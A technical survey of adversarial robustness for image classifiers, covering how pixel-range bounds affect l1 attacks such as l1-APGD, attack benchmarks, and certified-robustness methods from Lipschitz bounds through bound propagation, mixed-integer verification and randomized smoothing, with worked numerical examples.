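Croce and Hein state the general result in *Mind the Box* as Lemma 2.1. Let $P_S(u)$ be the exact projection of a point u onto the allowed set, and A(u) the result of projecting onto the l1 ball and then clipping. Then for every u,

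$$\|P_S(u) - x\|_1 \;\ge\; \|A(u) - x\|_1.$$

The inequality is strict if u is more than ε from x, the projection of u onto the l1 ball falls outside the box, and the exact projection uses the full budget. It can also be strict when the exact projection uses less than the full budget, if some pixel of u is in range and differs from the same pixel of x. The shortcut therefore prevents the attack from reaching some allowed images near the surface of the l1 ball, where the most harmful ones usually are.

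In their simulations with random images and gradients, the loss was worst for steps that changed fewer than 50 pixel values. The exact projections stayed on the surface of the ball, while the shortcut produced points far inside it. SLIDE takes steps this sparse, changing about 31 of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image each time.

The exact projection costs little more than the shortcut. If $r_i$ is again the available range, this time in the direction from $x_i$ to $u_i$, pixel i moves from $x_i$ towards $u_i$ by

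$$\max\big(0,\; \min(|u_i - x_i| - \lambda,\; r_i)\big),$$

and λ is the number that makes these moves add up to ε. If they add up to no more than ε at λ = 0, clipping alone is enough. Otherwise, one sort of 2d breakpoints finds λ, in time proportional to d log d.

### What l1-APGD changed

Croce and Hein built this projection into l1-APGD, an attack that adjusts how many pixel values it changes per step as it runs. It starts by changing a fifth of all pixel values at each step, which lets it explore quickly. After every 4% of its iterations, it resets this number to two thirds of the values changed in the best image so far. The step size starts at ε. If the number of changed values has stopped falling, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. Otherwise, it resets the step size to ε.

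The version used for testing also begins outside the budget. It spends 30% of its iterations in an l1 ball of radius 3ε, another 30% at 2ε, and the rest at ε, always staying within the box. The most harmful images tend to lie on the surface of the allowed set, where they are hard to reach, but they are in the interior of a larger ball.

The comparison with SLIDE used 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, an l1 budget of 12 and 100 iterations for each attack. The table shows results for six of the twelve models tested.

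| Model | No attack | SLIDE | l1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein, trained against l1 | 87.1% | 66.6% | 61.3% |
| Maini et al. (averaged losses), trained against l1, l2 and l-infinity | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.4% |
| Augustin et al., trained against l2 | 91.1% | 48.8% | 37.1% |
| Rice et al., trained against l2 | 89.1% | 32.3% | 27.1% |
| Carmon et al., trained against l-infinity | 90.3% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
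| Xiao et al., misleading gradients | 79.4% | 33.3% | 41.4% |

SLIDE overestimated robust accuracy relative to l1-APGD for every model but the last, by up to 11.7 percentage points. The last model's gradients are of little help in finding adversarial examples, and an attack that uses only the model's output scores reduced its robust accuracy to 20.2%.

To see how much of the gap comes from the projection, Croce and Hein ran SLIDE, l1-APGD and the attack of Maini and colleagues on two of the models, with both the shortcut and the exact projection. The exact projection improved almost every result, but it helped the two older attacks only slightly and l1-APGD much more. l1-APGD also beat both older attacks with 25 iterations to their 100. So most of its advantage over SLIDE must come from the adaptive search or from combining that search with the exact projection. Even with the best of five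 settings for its fixed number of pixels, chosen separately for each model, SLIDE beat l1-APGD only on the model with misleading gradients.

The box also matters for attacks that don't use gradients. The Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. The original version creates each perturbation on the surface of the norm ball and then clips the result to the box. Croce and Hein found that this performed poorly in l1, so their version triples the candidate perturbation and projects it onto the intersection of the ball and the box.

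### How weak attacks inflate robustness

Robust accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on the true value, since an image that survives may still have an adversarial example that the attack missed. Every failure described so far therefore makes the model look more robust than it is. The overestimate can be large. One CIFAR-10 model had a published l1 robust accuracy of 59.6% at a budget of 12, which Croce and Hein's ensemble of attacks, built around l1-APGD, reduced to 7.6%. For the model of Maini and colleagues in the table, the figure fell from 54% to 46.8%.

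The pixel bounds are only one source of such errors. When Croce and Hein tested FAB, they also attacked a defence on which ordinary PGD left 90.2% of images correctly classified. Dividing the network's scores by a million and enlarging PGD's step size reduced that figure to 2.5%, and FAB reduced it to 0.3%. Ordinary PGD had failed because very large scores made the gradient of the loss vanish numerically, so a perfect projection would not have helped.

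A weak attack is a bigger problem when researchers train with it. In one of Croce and Hein's adversarial training runs with SLIDE, the network stayed very robust against SLIDE, but its robust accuracy against l1-APGD fell close to zero. Training with l1-APGD avoided this. Croce and Hein suspect that SLIDE's examples all change a similar number of pixels, so the network learns to resist only examples of that kind, but they leave the explanation open.

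### Benchmarks and results outside the box

Benchmarks help expose weak attacks by running many attacks under the same conditions. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) presents the benchmark that *Evaluating the Evaluators* summarises. The benchmark allows each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It keeps the smallest distance that any attack found for each image, then scores each attack by how closely its distances match these best ones, with 100% for a perfect match.

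In l1 on CIFAR-10, the original code of l1-APGD scored 90.9%, second to the PDPGD attack at 93.2%. On ImageNet, l1-APGD scored 98% and PDPGD 97.3%. DeepFool was among the weakest l2 attacks on CIFAR-10, with scores of 40.6% and 32.3% in two libraries. A low score can have a cause unrelated to the box. The library that gave DeepFool 32.3% contains a version of APGD that scored only about 26% in l1, which Cinà and colleagues traced to a default of five random starts instead of one. The extra starts used up the allowed passes before the attack could try smaller budgets.

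The top attack in l0 was *σ-zero* (2024), by some of the same researchers, with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. The number of changed pixels jumps as soon as a pixel changes at all, so it has no useful gradient. The attack replaces it with the smooth sum

$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma},$$

in which each term is 0 for an unchanged pixel and close to 1 for one whose squared change is much larger than σ.

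An l0 ranking is meaningful only if the attacks respect the pixel bounds. If pixels can take any real value, changing one pixel with a non-zero weight is always enough to change the decision of a two-class linear classifier, so the unconstrained l0 distance is 1. With pixel bounds, the attacker must change enough pixels that the products of their weights and available ranges add up to the margin. In the four-pixel example, these products are 0, 0.6, 1 and 0.5 and the margin is 1.5, so the box-constrained distance is two pixels.

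Cinà and colleagues include the box in their definition of the problem, but their printed algorithm records the norm of the attack's result without testing whether the pixels are in range. If an implementation of the benchmark also lacks this test, one faulty attack can distort the scores of the others. Suppose that three images have box-constrained distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, and that one attack finds all three exactly, scoring 100%. If another attack then returns an out-of-range vector at distance 0.1 for the third image, the exact attack's score falls to 40%.

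Checking only whether an attack's final output is within the pixel bounds might not be enough. Some attacks return their last point instead of their best, so AttackBench monitors the inputs that an attack sends to the network and keeps the best adversarial one. If an attack leaves the bounds during its search and clips only at the end, AttackBench could credit it with an out-of-bounds input.

Results outside the box make a model look less robust on images than it is, whereas weak attacks make it look more robust. A benchmark can avoid counting such results by clipping every candidate before recording it, running the network again on the clipped image and measuring the norm from that image. If the label has gone back to the original, the candidate doesn't count. A clipping layer in front of the network during the attack would also keep out-of-range vectors from counting, but it would create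 the flat spots that Carlini and Wagner describe and weaken some gradient attacks.

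## Certificates computed from the network's weights

A failed attack gives no bound on the size of the minimal perturbation, so a guarantee has to come from the network itself. The methods below use the network's weights to calculate a limit on how far the margin can fall near an image. They differ mainly in whether and where the calculation includes the pixel bounds.

A small network helps to compare them. It has two pixels, two ReLUs and two classes, and the margin of the predicted class at an input z is

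$$m(z) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + 0.05) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2 - 0.2) - 0.15.$$

The image is x = (0, 0.5), one black pixel and one mid-grey pixel. Both ReLUs are on at x, and the margin is 0.25. Over real vectors, the nearest tie in l2 is at (−0.05, 0.35), so ρ is 0.158. An attacker who must submit an image cannot darken the first pixel, which is already black, and has to darken the second to 0.25, so ρ_box is 0.25. A correct certificate can therefore be at most 0.158 over real vectors and at most 0.25 over images.

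### Dividing the margin by a rate

Dividing the margin m(x) by a Lipschitz constant L gives a certified radius. The smallest valid L is hard to compute, but any upper bound on it also works. In l2, a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix stretches distances by at most the matrix's spectral norm, and a ReLU never stretches them, so the product of the layers' norms is a valid L that is easy to compute. In the small network, the first layer has norm 1 and the second has norm √5, so the certified radius is 0.25/√5 ≈ 0.112.

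This certificate holds for all real vectors, including images, but the pixel bounds do not increase its radius, even if a clipping layer comes first. Clipping raises the network's true unconstrained distance from 0.158 to 0.25, as the proof about clipped classifiers implies. But the clipping layer has a rate of 1, so the product remains √5 and the certified radius remains 0.112.

Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem uses the margin's fastest rate of change near the image instead of a global one, and the search for that rate can skip invalid inputs. This helps if some part of the network is active only outside the box. For example, subtracting 3 ReLU(−z₁) from the margin changes nothing for valid images, but raises the gradient from (2, 1) to (5, 1) when z₁ is just below black. Searching the whole l2 ball of radius 0.3 then lowers the certified radius to 0.25/√26 = 0.049, while searching only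 the part inside the box leaves it at 0.112.

For a linear classifier, this restriction gains nothing at all, because the gradient is the same everywhere. The black pixel's weight still counts in full, although no attacker can use it. A slightly longer argument removes that weight. Let g(z) be the gradient of the margin at z. If x + δ is an image, the straight line from x to x + δ lies in the box, and the margin falls along it by

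$$m(x) - m(x+\delta) = -\int_0^1 \langle g(x+t\delta), \delta\rangle\,dt.$$

A black pixel can only become brighter and a white pixel can only become darker, so changing them lowers the margin only if the gradient entry is negative for the black pixel or positive for the white one. We can therefore set the entries of black and white pixels that don't meet this condition to zero before taking the dual norm. In the small network, this leaves only the second pixel, with a rate of 1, and the certified radius rises to 0.25, which is the exact box-constrained distance.

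In the earlier four-pixel linear example, the same step raises the l2 radius from 0.274 to 0.401. The exact distance is 0.449. The gap remains because the second pixel reaches its bound on the way to the decision boundary, and the argument uses only the direction in which each pixel can move, not how far.

Lipschitz bounds are also useful in training. Croce and colleagues evaluated an MNIST network with one hidden layer, trained with Hein and Andriushchenko's method to keep its outputs' rates of change low. They estimated its robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies with or without a perturbation within the budget. For the upper bound, they used a certificate by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, which gives tighter bounds than the Lipschitz certificate on the same network. At an l2 budget of 0.3, an attack showed that the robust error was at least 2.5%, and the certificate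 showed that it was at most 7.2%. For a network with ordinary adversarial training, the certificate could only show that it was at most 16.9%.

### Distances to the planes where ReLUs switch

The linear-region certificate of Croce and colleagues needs no bound on a rate, because a ReLU network is exactly affine near x. Within that region, the input to hidden unit j is $\langle V_j, z\rangle + a_j$ and the score of class s is $\langle U_s, z\rangle + b_s$, for vectors that one pass through the network supplies. Without pixel bounds, the distances to the nearest switch and the nearest tie are

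$$d_B = \min_j \frac{|\langle V_j, x\rangle + a_j|}{\|V_j\|_q}, \qquad d_D = \min_{s\neq c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_s(x)}{\|U_c - U_s\|_q}.$$

As before, the smaller of the two is a lower bound on the unconstrained distance, and it is exact if it is $d_D$.

In the small network, the first ReLU switches off when the first pixel reaches −0.05, so $d_B$ is 0.05. The distance $d_D$ is 0.112, and the certificate gives a lower bound of only 0.05, which is weaker than the Lipschitz certificate's bound.

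The first ReLU never switches off inside the box, so its plane does not affect the calculation. The second ReLU switches at a distance of 0.3. The nearest tie inside the box is closer, at 0.25, so 0.25 is the exact box-constrained distance. Comparing the two distances is still valid because the line from x to any other image stays in the box and can cross only planes that pass through it.

That example shows a larger gain from the box than the 20% average that Croce and colleagues report. They do not break the average down by dataset or norm, and it covers only the lower bounds from their own method.

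The algorithm can also extend the certificate beyond the first region. It crosses the nearest plane, flips the corresponding ReLU and recomputes the affine functions on the other side. It then searches the new region for a tie nearer than the best one so far, and the distance to the next plane in the list becomes the new lower bound. If the nearest known tie is closer than that plane, its distance is the exact minimum. In the small network without pixel bounds, one extra region is enough to find the exact distance of 0.158. The implementation stops after at most five neighbouring regions.

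The table compares average certified l2 radii for networks that the researchers trained with their own method. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and the traffic signs are colour photographs.

| Network | First region only | With neighbouring regions | Wong and Kolter's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| MNIST, ten hidden layers | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
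| Fashion-MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Traffic signs, one hidden layer | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The first two columns already include the pixel bounds, and even with them the certificate is much looser than Wong and Kolter's on MNIST. This is because an image usually lies close to a plane where some ReLU switches, and crossing that plane often has little effect on the label.

Training can push those planes away. For each training image, Croce and colleagues add the penalty

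$$\max\Big(0,\, 1-\frac{d_B}{\gamma_B}\Big) + \max\Big(0,\, 1-\frac{d_D}{\gamma_D}\Big),$$

where $d_D$ counts as negative if the network misclassifies the image, and γ_B and γ_D are the distances at which the penalty stops. Both terms are necessary. With only the second, the average lower bound for the one-hidden-layer MNIST network was 0.35 instead of 0.69, although the average upper bound from attacks was 1.69 in both cases. (These lower bounds come from Wong and Kolter's method.)

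For one network trained on traffic signs, the linear-region method found the exact minimum perturbation for 12,596 of 12,630 test images. The Carlini–Wagner attack's perturbation was at least 10% larger than the minimum for 2,330 images, and at least 20% larger for 1,145. The attack took 16,327 seconds, compared with 1,701 seconds for the linear-region method.

That attack returns only valid images, so the comparison is fair only if the exact minima were also computed with the pixel bounds. The theorem in the paper's main text omits the bounds and an appendix adds them, but the paper does not state which version it used here. If it used the version without bounds, part of the excess over the exact minima comes from the pixel bounds and not from a weakness of the attack.

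### Linear bounds within a budget

The linear functions that Liu and colleagues use to bound the margin from below are valid within a preset budget ε. To construct them, the program first computes the range of inputs that each ReLU can receive within that budget. If a ReLU's input t lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t) \;\ge\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,t.$$

A ReLU that is always on or always off is already linear, so only the others need to be approximated with lines. Replacing every ReLU with its line gives one linear function of the pixels for each rival class. The planes where these functions equal zero form a "polyhedral envelope".

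Take the small network with an l2 budget of 0.2 and no pixel bounds. The first ReLU's input lies between −0.15 and 0.25, so its line has slope 0.25/0.4 = 0.625. The second is always on. The margin is therefore at least

$$2 \times 0.625\,(z_1 + 0.05) + (z_2 - 0.2) - 0.15 = 1.25\,z_1 + z_2 - 0.2875,$$

which is 0.2125 at x. The weights (1.25, 1) have l2 norm 1.60, so this function reaches zero at a distance of 0.133. This is within the budget, so it is the certified radius.

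Earlier methods, such as Fast-Lin, only check whether the linear function stays positive for every perturbation within the budget. Here its lowest value is 0.2125 − 0.2 × 1.60 ≈ −0.11, so they give no certificate at this budget. Liu and colleagues get a smaller but still useful radius from the same linear function.

To include the pixel bounds, they measure the distance to each plane inside the box by clipping and solving again, as they do for linear classifiers. But they describe this change only for the final distance, and derive the linear bounds over the whole norm ball. Applying the pixel bounds from the start would also narrow the range of inputs to each ReLU. In the small network, the first ReLU would then always be on, and the linear function would equal the margin exactly. The table gives the certified l2 radius for three budgets.

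| Budget | No pixel bounds | Pixel bounds in the final distance | Pixel bounds throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 0.133 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.3 | 0.136 | 0.208 | 0.250 |

At the largest budget, using the pixel bounds only at the end recovers about two thirds of the possible gain.

In this example, the distance to the planes (first column) rises from 0.125 to 0.136 as the budget grows from 0.1 to 0.3, because a flatter line for the first ReLU also reduces the norm in the denominator. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' remark that the distance always falls as the budget grows. The certificates remain valid, but a binary search that relies on the remark can miss the best budget.

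Partial results still speed up that search. If testing a budget of 0.2 certifies a radius of 0.133, the search can rule out all budgets below 0.133, whereas a failed Fast-Lin check rules out none. Liu and colleagues found that this saved about 25% of the running time for networks with one hidden layer and about 10% for convolutional ones.

All the experiments confine the attacker to valid pixel values, so the results do not isolate the effect of the pixel bounds. With an l2 budget of 0.3, the average certified radius for an ordinarily trained one-hidden-layer MNIST network was 0.177 with Fast-Lin and 0.230 with the paper's method. For the ordinarily trained convolutional network, both averages were zero. The paper's method cannot certify even a smaller radius if the linear bound is already negative at the image itself.

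They also use the envelope in training, adding a penalty when an image is too close to its planes. On CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget of 0.1, their best network misclassified 25.8% of unperturbed test images and had no certificate at the full budget for 46.7%, including the misclassified ones. The corresponding figures for Wong and Kolter's training method were 40.2% and 49.0%. A network trained with adversarial training alone also misclassified 25.8%, but almost 100% of the images had no certificate.

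The paper assigns Fast-Lin the same certified error as its own method, on the grounds that both certify the full budget under the same condition. This holds only if both methods treat the pixel bounds the same way. In the small network with a budget of 0.2, the envelope method with the pixel bounds certifies the full budget, while Fast-Lin without them certifies nothing.

### Pixel bounds from the first layer onwards

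The simplest version of bound propagation, interval bound propagation, starts with an interval for each pixel. In l-infinity, these intervals describe the allowed inputs exactly, because the intersection of the norm ball and the pixel box is another box:

$$\max(0,\, x_i-\varepsilon) \;\le\; z_i \;\le\; \min(1,\, x_i+\varepsilon).$$

To find the lowest possible input to a hidden unit, the program takes the lower end of each pixel's interval where the weight is positive and the upper end where the weight is negative. The highest input uses the opposite ends. The ReLU then replaces negative ends with zero, and the program repeats the calculation for the next layer with the new intervals.

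Including the pixel bounds therefore takes just one clipping operation per interval end, and the rest of the program does not change. In the small network with an l-infinity budget of 0.2, the effect is as follows:

| Quantity | Without pixel bounds | With pixel bounds |
|---|---|---|
| First pixel | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| First ReLU's output | 0 to 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Second ReLU's output | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
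| Lower bound on the margin | −0.05 | 0.05 |

Only the calculation with pixel bounds proves that the label cannot change. No method could prove this without the bounds, because the smallest unconstrained perturbation that changes the label has an l-infinity norm of 0.15.

For an image at a corner of the box, each pixel's interval has length ε instead of 2ε, provided that ε is at most 1. The input interval of every first-layer ReLU is therefore exactly half as wide, whatever the signs of the weights. Fewer ReLUs then have intervals that contain both positive and negative inputs, and only those ReLUs need an approximation.

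Intervals lose track of the fact that hidden units depend on the same pixels. More precise methods, including Fast-Lin and its successor CROWN, carry linear functions of the pixels instead, and compute the lowest value over the allowed inputs at the end. In l-infinity, the pixel intervals again make this exact. For a ball in another norm, the usual formula for the lowest value is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(\langle w, x+\delta\rangle + b\big) = \langle w,x\rangle + b - \varepsilon\,\|w\|_q.$$

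This formula contains no pixel bounds. A verifier that uses it in l2 or l1 proves its result for all real vectors, even if the user cares only about images.

The pixel bounds can be used in several ways to tighten the usual certificate. In the four-pixel linear example, the margin is 1.5, the weights are (4, 3, −2, −1) and the l2 budget is 0.3. The usual formula allows the margin to fall by 0.3 × √30 = 1.64, so it does not certify the image. Leaving out the first pixel, which is black and cannot move in the harmful direction, reduces the possible fall to 0.3 × √14 = 1.12, which is small enough to certify the image. The largest fall possible within both the l2 budget and the pixel bounds is 1.10, with the second pixel at its bound and the last two sharing the remaining budget.

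Computing the exact answer requires the capped solution for linear functions, which involves a sort that takes longer than computing a norm. A verifier has to repeat this sort for every hidden unit whose input it bounds. Leaving out blocked pixels requires no sort and gives most of the improvement when the budget is small and many pixels start at a bound, as on MNIST.

Another option is to enclose the l2 ball in a box, intersect that box with the pixel bounds, and use the tighter of the resulting bound and the usual one. This works well for a unit that depends on a few pixels. But if a unit has 784 equal weights, the box lets every pixel move by ε, so the unit's value can fall 28 times as far as it can over the ball. Even if the pixel bounds block half of these moves, the factor is still 14.

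Whether intervals or linear functions work better also depends on how the network was trained. Liu and colleagues tested both on convolutional MNIST networks with an l2 budget of 0.3. For a network trained with Wong and Kolter's method, the certified error was 5.8% with linear functions and 100% with intervals. For a network trained for interval bounds, it was 51.1% with linear functions and 11.7% with intervals. They also note that linear bounds become looser in deeper networks, whichever version one uses. Exact pixel intervals at the input do not reduce the looseness that later layers add.

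### Exact verification with on-off choices

Mixed-integer verification removes the approximation by treating each ReLU's state as a choice that the solver has to make. The verifier of Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake works in this way. If a ReLU's input t lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output y must satisfy

$$y\ge 0,\quad y\ge t,\quad y\le u\,a,\quad y\le t-l\,(1-a),\quad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

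Setting a = 1 forces y = t, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. If every other condition is linear, each combination of these choices gives one linear program, but the solver can usually rule out many combinations at once.

Pixel bounds are linear conditions, so the solver can enforce them exactly by giving each pixel variable its lower and upper limits. They also reduce the number of choices the solver must make, because they narrow the range between l and u. In the small network with an l-infinity budget of 0.2, the solver must choose whether the first ReLU is on or off if there are no pixel bounds. With pixel bounds, both ReLUs are always on, so one linear program is enough.

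The reduction in computation for a real network depends on how many ReLUs become fixed. With k unfixed ReLUs, there are up to 2^k combinations of active and inactive states, so fixing ten more can reduce the worst-case number by a factor of about a thousand.

Croce and colleagues ran this verifier with a limit of 120 seconds per image. In l2, where the budget is a quadratic constraint rather than a linear one, it almost always timed out, so they used it only for l-infinity. The table gives their results for convolutional networks, with budgets of 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The upper bounds count an image as safe if either this verifier or Wong and Kolter's method certified it.

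| Dataset and training | Test error | Robust error, at least | Robust error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.9% | 74.0% | 100% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.8% | 3.0% | 100% |
| MNIST, Wong and Kolter | 1.3% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| MNIST, linear-region penalty and adversarial | 1.2% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 27.0% | 52.5% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter | 38.9% | 46.6% | 48.0% |
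| CIFAR-10, linear-region penalty and adversarial | 35.4% | 47.9% | 54.2% |

The network in the second row could be the most robust of the four on MNIST or hardly robust at all, because the attacks found few adversarial examples but the verifiers certified no images. Adding the linear-region penalty eliminates the gap between the attack and verification results, because images then lie further from the planes where ReLUs switch and the solver has fewer cases to check.

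The running times are consistent with this explanation. Checking 1,000 MNIST images took almost 2,000 minutes for an ordinarily trained network, and the verifier certified only 1% of them. For networks trained with different strengths of the penalty, checking took 35 to 79 minutes, and the verifier certified 99.3% to 100% of the images. On this evidence, training affects exact verification far more than a 20% gain in a lower bound from the pixel limits does.

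### When only a few pixels may change

Verifying robustness to attacks that change at most t pixels requires pixel bounds. Without them, a single changed pixel could take any real value, so the bounds on the hidden units would be infinite from the first layer.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen built their sum of the t largest pixel contributions into GPUPoly, an existing bound-propagation program. For a colour pixel, they first add the contributions of its three channels, because the attacker may change all three.

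On its own, the new version is still often too loose. The researchers tested it on the first 100 test images for each of eight networks, with t = 1 and every pixel open to attack. The table compares its results with an exact verifier's. PGD in a network's name means it was adversarially trained with projected gradient descent.

| Dataset | Network | Images robust to any one-pixel change | Certified by bound propagation |
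|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6×200, PGD | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST | ConvSmall | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST | ConvSmall, PGD | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST | ConvMed, PGD | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ConvSmall, PGD | 75 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ConvMed, PGD | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvSmall, PGD | 61 | 0 |

The certificates lose tightness because they replace ReLUs with linear bounds when a pixel can move across its whole range. The set of inputs adds no further loss, since the minimum of each linear function over it is exact.

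A complete verifier can avoid most of this loss by splitting the problem. For MNIST and t = 3, there are about 80 million ways to choose the pixels, too many to check one by one. The existing verifier CoVerD chooses larger sets of pixels so that every group of t pixels lies in at least one set. It uses GPUPoly to try to prove that the label cannot change when the pixels in a set vary, and splits the set into smaller ones if the proof fails. Larger sets require fewer proofs, as long as the proofs succeed.

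The original CoVerD let all pixels in a set vary at once, so a proof for a set of 100 pixels had to cover changes to all 100. The new bounds allow at most t of them to change in any one attack. Proofs therefore succeed for larger sets, and CoVerD needs fewer calls to GPUPoly. Without the new bounds, it can make up to a million calls.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen compared the two versions on CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, using eight GPUs and a five-hour limit per image. On robust images, the new version was 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast as the original, depending on the network, with a geometric mean of 3.16. These ratios exclude images on which the original timed out in all three runs. The new version was sometimes slower, but only on images that both versions finished within minutes.

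Both versions enforce pixel bounds, so the speed-up comes from limiting how many pixels may change. A third version, which limits the total change with the l1-like polytope but lets individual pixels leave the valid range, is a better test of the bounds' effect. It was substantially slower than the version over the convex hull.

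## Certificates from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing returns the label that the network gives most often to noisy copies of an image. The frequency of that label is enough to certify a radius, so the method doesn't use the network's weights and works for networks of any size or design. Pixel bounds complicate this method because almost none of the noisy copies are valid images.

### From a probability to a radius

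In this section, f(z) is the label that a classifier gives to z, not its scores. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from a base classifier f, which can be any function from real vectors to labels. From it they define the smoothed classifier

$$\bar f(x) = \arg\max_c\, P\big(f(x+\xi) = c\big), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

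Every pixel value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, which is the same for all inputs. Suppose the base classifier returns class A for a noisy copy of x with probability $p_A$, and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. Then the smoothed classifier returns A at every x + δ with $\|\delta\|_2 < R$, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

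Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)$ is about 1.645. Since $p_B$ is at most $1 - p_A$, the radius is at least the simpler expression $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is 0.82 when σ = 0.5 and $p_A$ = 0.95.

The proof for two classes looks for the worst base classifier that is consistent with what we know. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. We know only that class A fills a region with probability $p_A$ under the original cloud, and we want the region of this kind that has the lowest probability under the shifted cloud. The best choice includes the points where the shifted density is lowest relative to the original one. For two Gaussians that differ by a shift, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst region is everything on one side of a plane perpendicular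 to δ. Under the shifted cloud, its probability is

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which exceeds 1/2 exactly when $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. In the example, class A still has a probability of at least 74% after a perturbation of norm 0.5.

The worst case is a linear classifier, and the certificate is exact for linear classifiers. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a two-class linear classifier doesn't change any of its labels, and that R equals the distance to the plane where the scores tie. For the four-pixel classifier from earlier, R is therefore 0.274 for every σ, which is the unconstrained l2 distance and is smaller than the box-constrained distance of 0.449.

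### Estimating the probability

For a large network, nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the most frequent class and 100,000 new ones to compute a lower confidence bound on its probability. This bound replaces $p_A$ in the formula. Each run has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large, so a test on 10,000 images can include up to ten false certificates on average. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) demonstrates on CIFAR-10 that rounding errors can also invalidate the guarantee.

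The number of samples limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ is only $0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993$, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. A larger σ raises this limit but makes the copies harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks on noisy images and report these results:

| l2 radius | Images correctly classified and certified | Accuracy without an attack | Best σ |
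|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

The third row probably contains a misprint, because σ = 0.50 cannot certify a radius above 1.91 with 100,000 samples. On CIFAR-10, smoothing with a 110-layer network certified more images than Wong and Kolter's method at every radius. When both methods used the same small network, smoothing still certified more images at all but the smallest radii.

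Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) reduces this time when the goal is only to decide whether an image is robust at a given radius. His method updates the confidence interval as samples arrive, so the program can stop as soon as the answer is clear. He also tightens the interval by adding a random choice to the way it is computed, which helps most when nearly all the noisy copies receive the same label.

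The certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, but a deployed program only estimates that classifier's label from samples. Cohen and colleagues' program abstains when the vote among the samples is too close. On ImageNet, it abstained for 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each image and for 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can make it abstain more often with a perturbation that stays within the certified radius but brings the vote close to a tie.

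### Noisy copies outside the box

With σ = 0.5, noise pushes a black pixel out of range about 52% of the time and a mid-grey pixel about 32% of the time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so virtually every noisy copy lies outside the box.

This does not invalidate the proof, which allows any base classifier on real vectors. The certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier $\bar f$ predicts the same class at every real vector within R of x, including every image. R is therefore a lower bound on both ρ and ρ_box for $\bar f$. It is not a bound for the base network f, so an adversarial example for f does not refute the certificate.

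An engineer may clip each noisy copy before the network classifies it. The theorem still applies as long as the program clips both when it estimates $p_A$ and when it makes predictions, because clipping followed by f is itself a base classifier. The smoothed classifier with clipping is different from the one without it, so its probabilities and radii can differ too.

The proof above does not apply if the noise is restricted to values that keep each noisy copy in range, because the distribution of the noise then depends on the image. A black pixel can receive only positive noise, and a white pixel only negative noise, so changing the image does more than shift the distribution of noisy copies.

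Drawing only noise that keeps the noisy copies in the box can produce a false certificate. Suppose each pixel receives noise drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5. For ordinary uniform noise on [−s, s], the l1 radius is $2s(p_A - 1/2)$, as a later calculation confirms, so here it is 0.5 if $p_A = 1$. Now take an image with two black pixels and a base classifier that returns A when both values are at most 0.5. With the restricted noise, the copies are spread evenly over $[0, 0.5]^2$, and all of them get label A. If an attacker brightens both pixels to 0.22, the copies are spread evenly over $[0, 0.72]^2$. The probability of A is then $(0.5/0.72)^2 \approx 0.48$, so the label changes at an l1 distance of 0.44, inside the supposed radius of 0.5.

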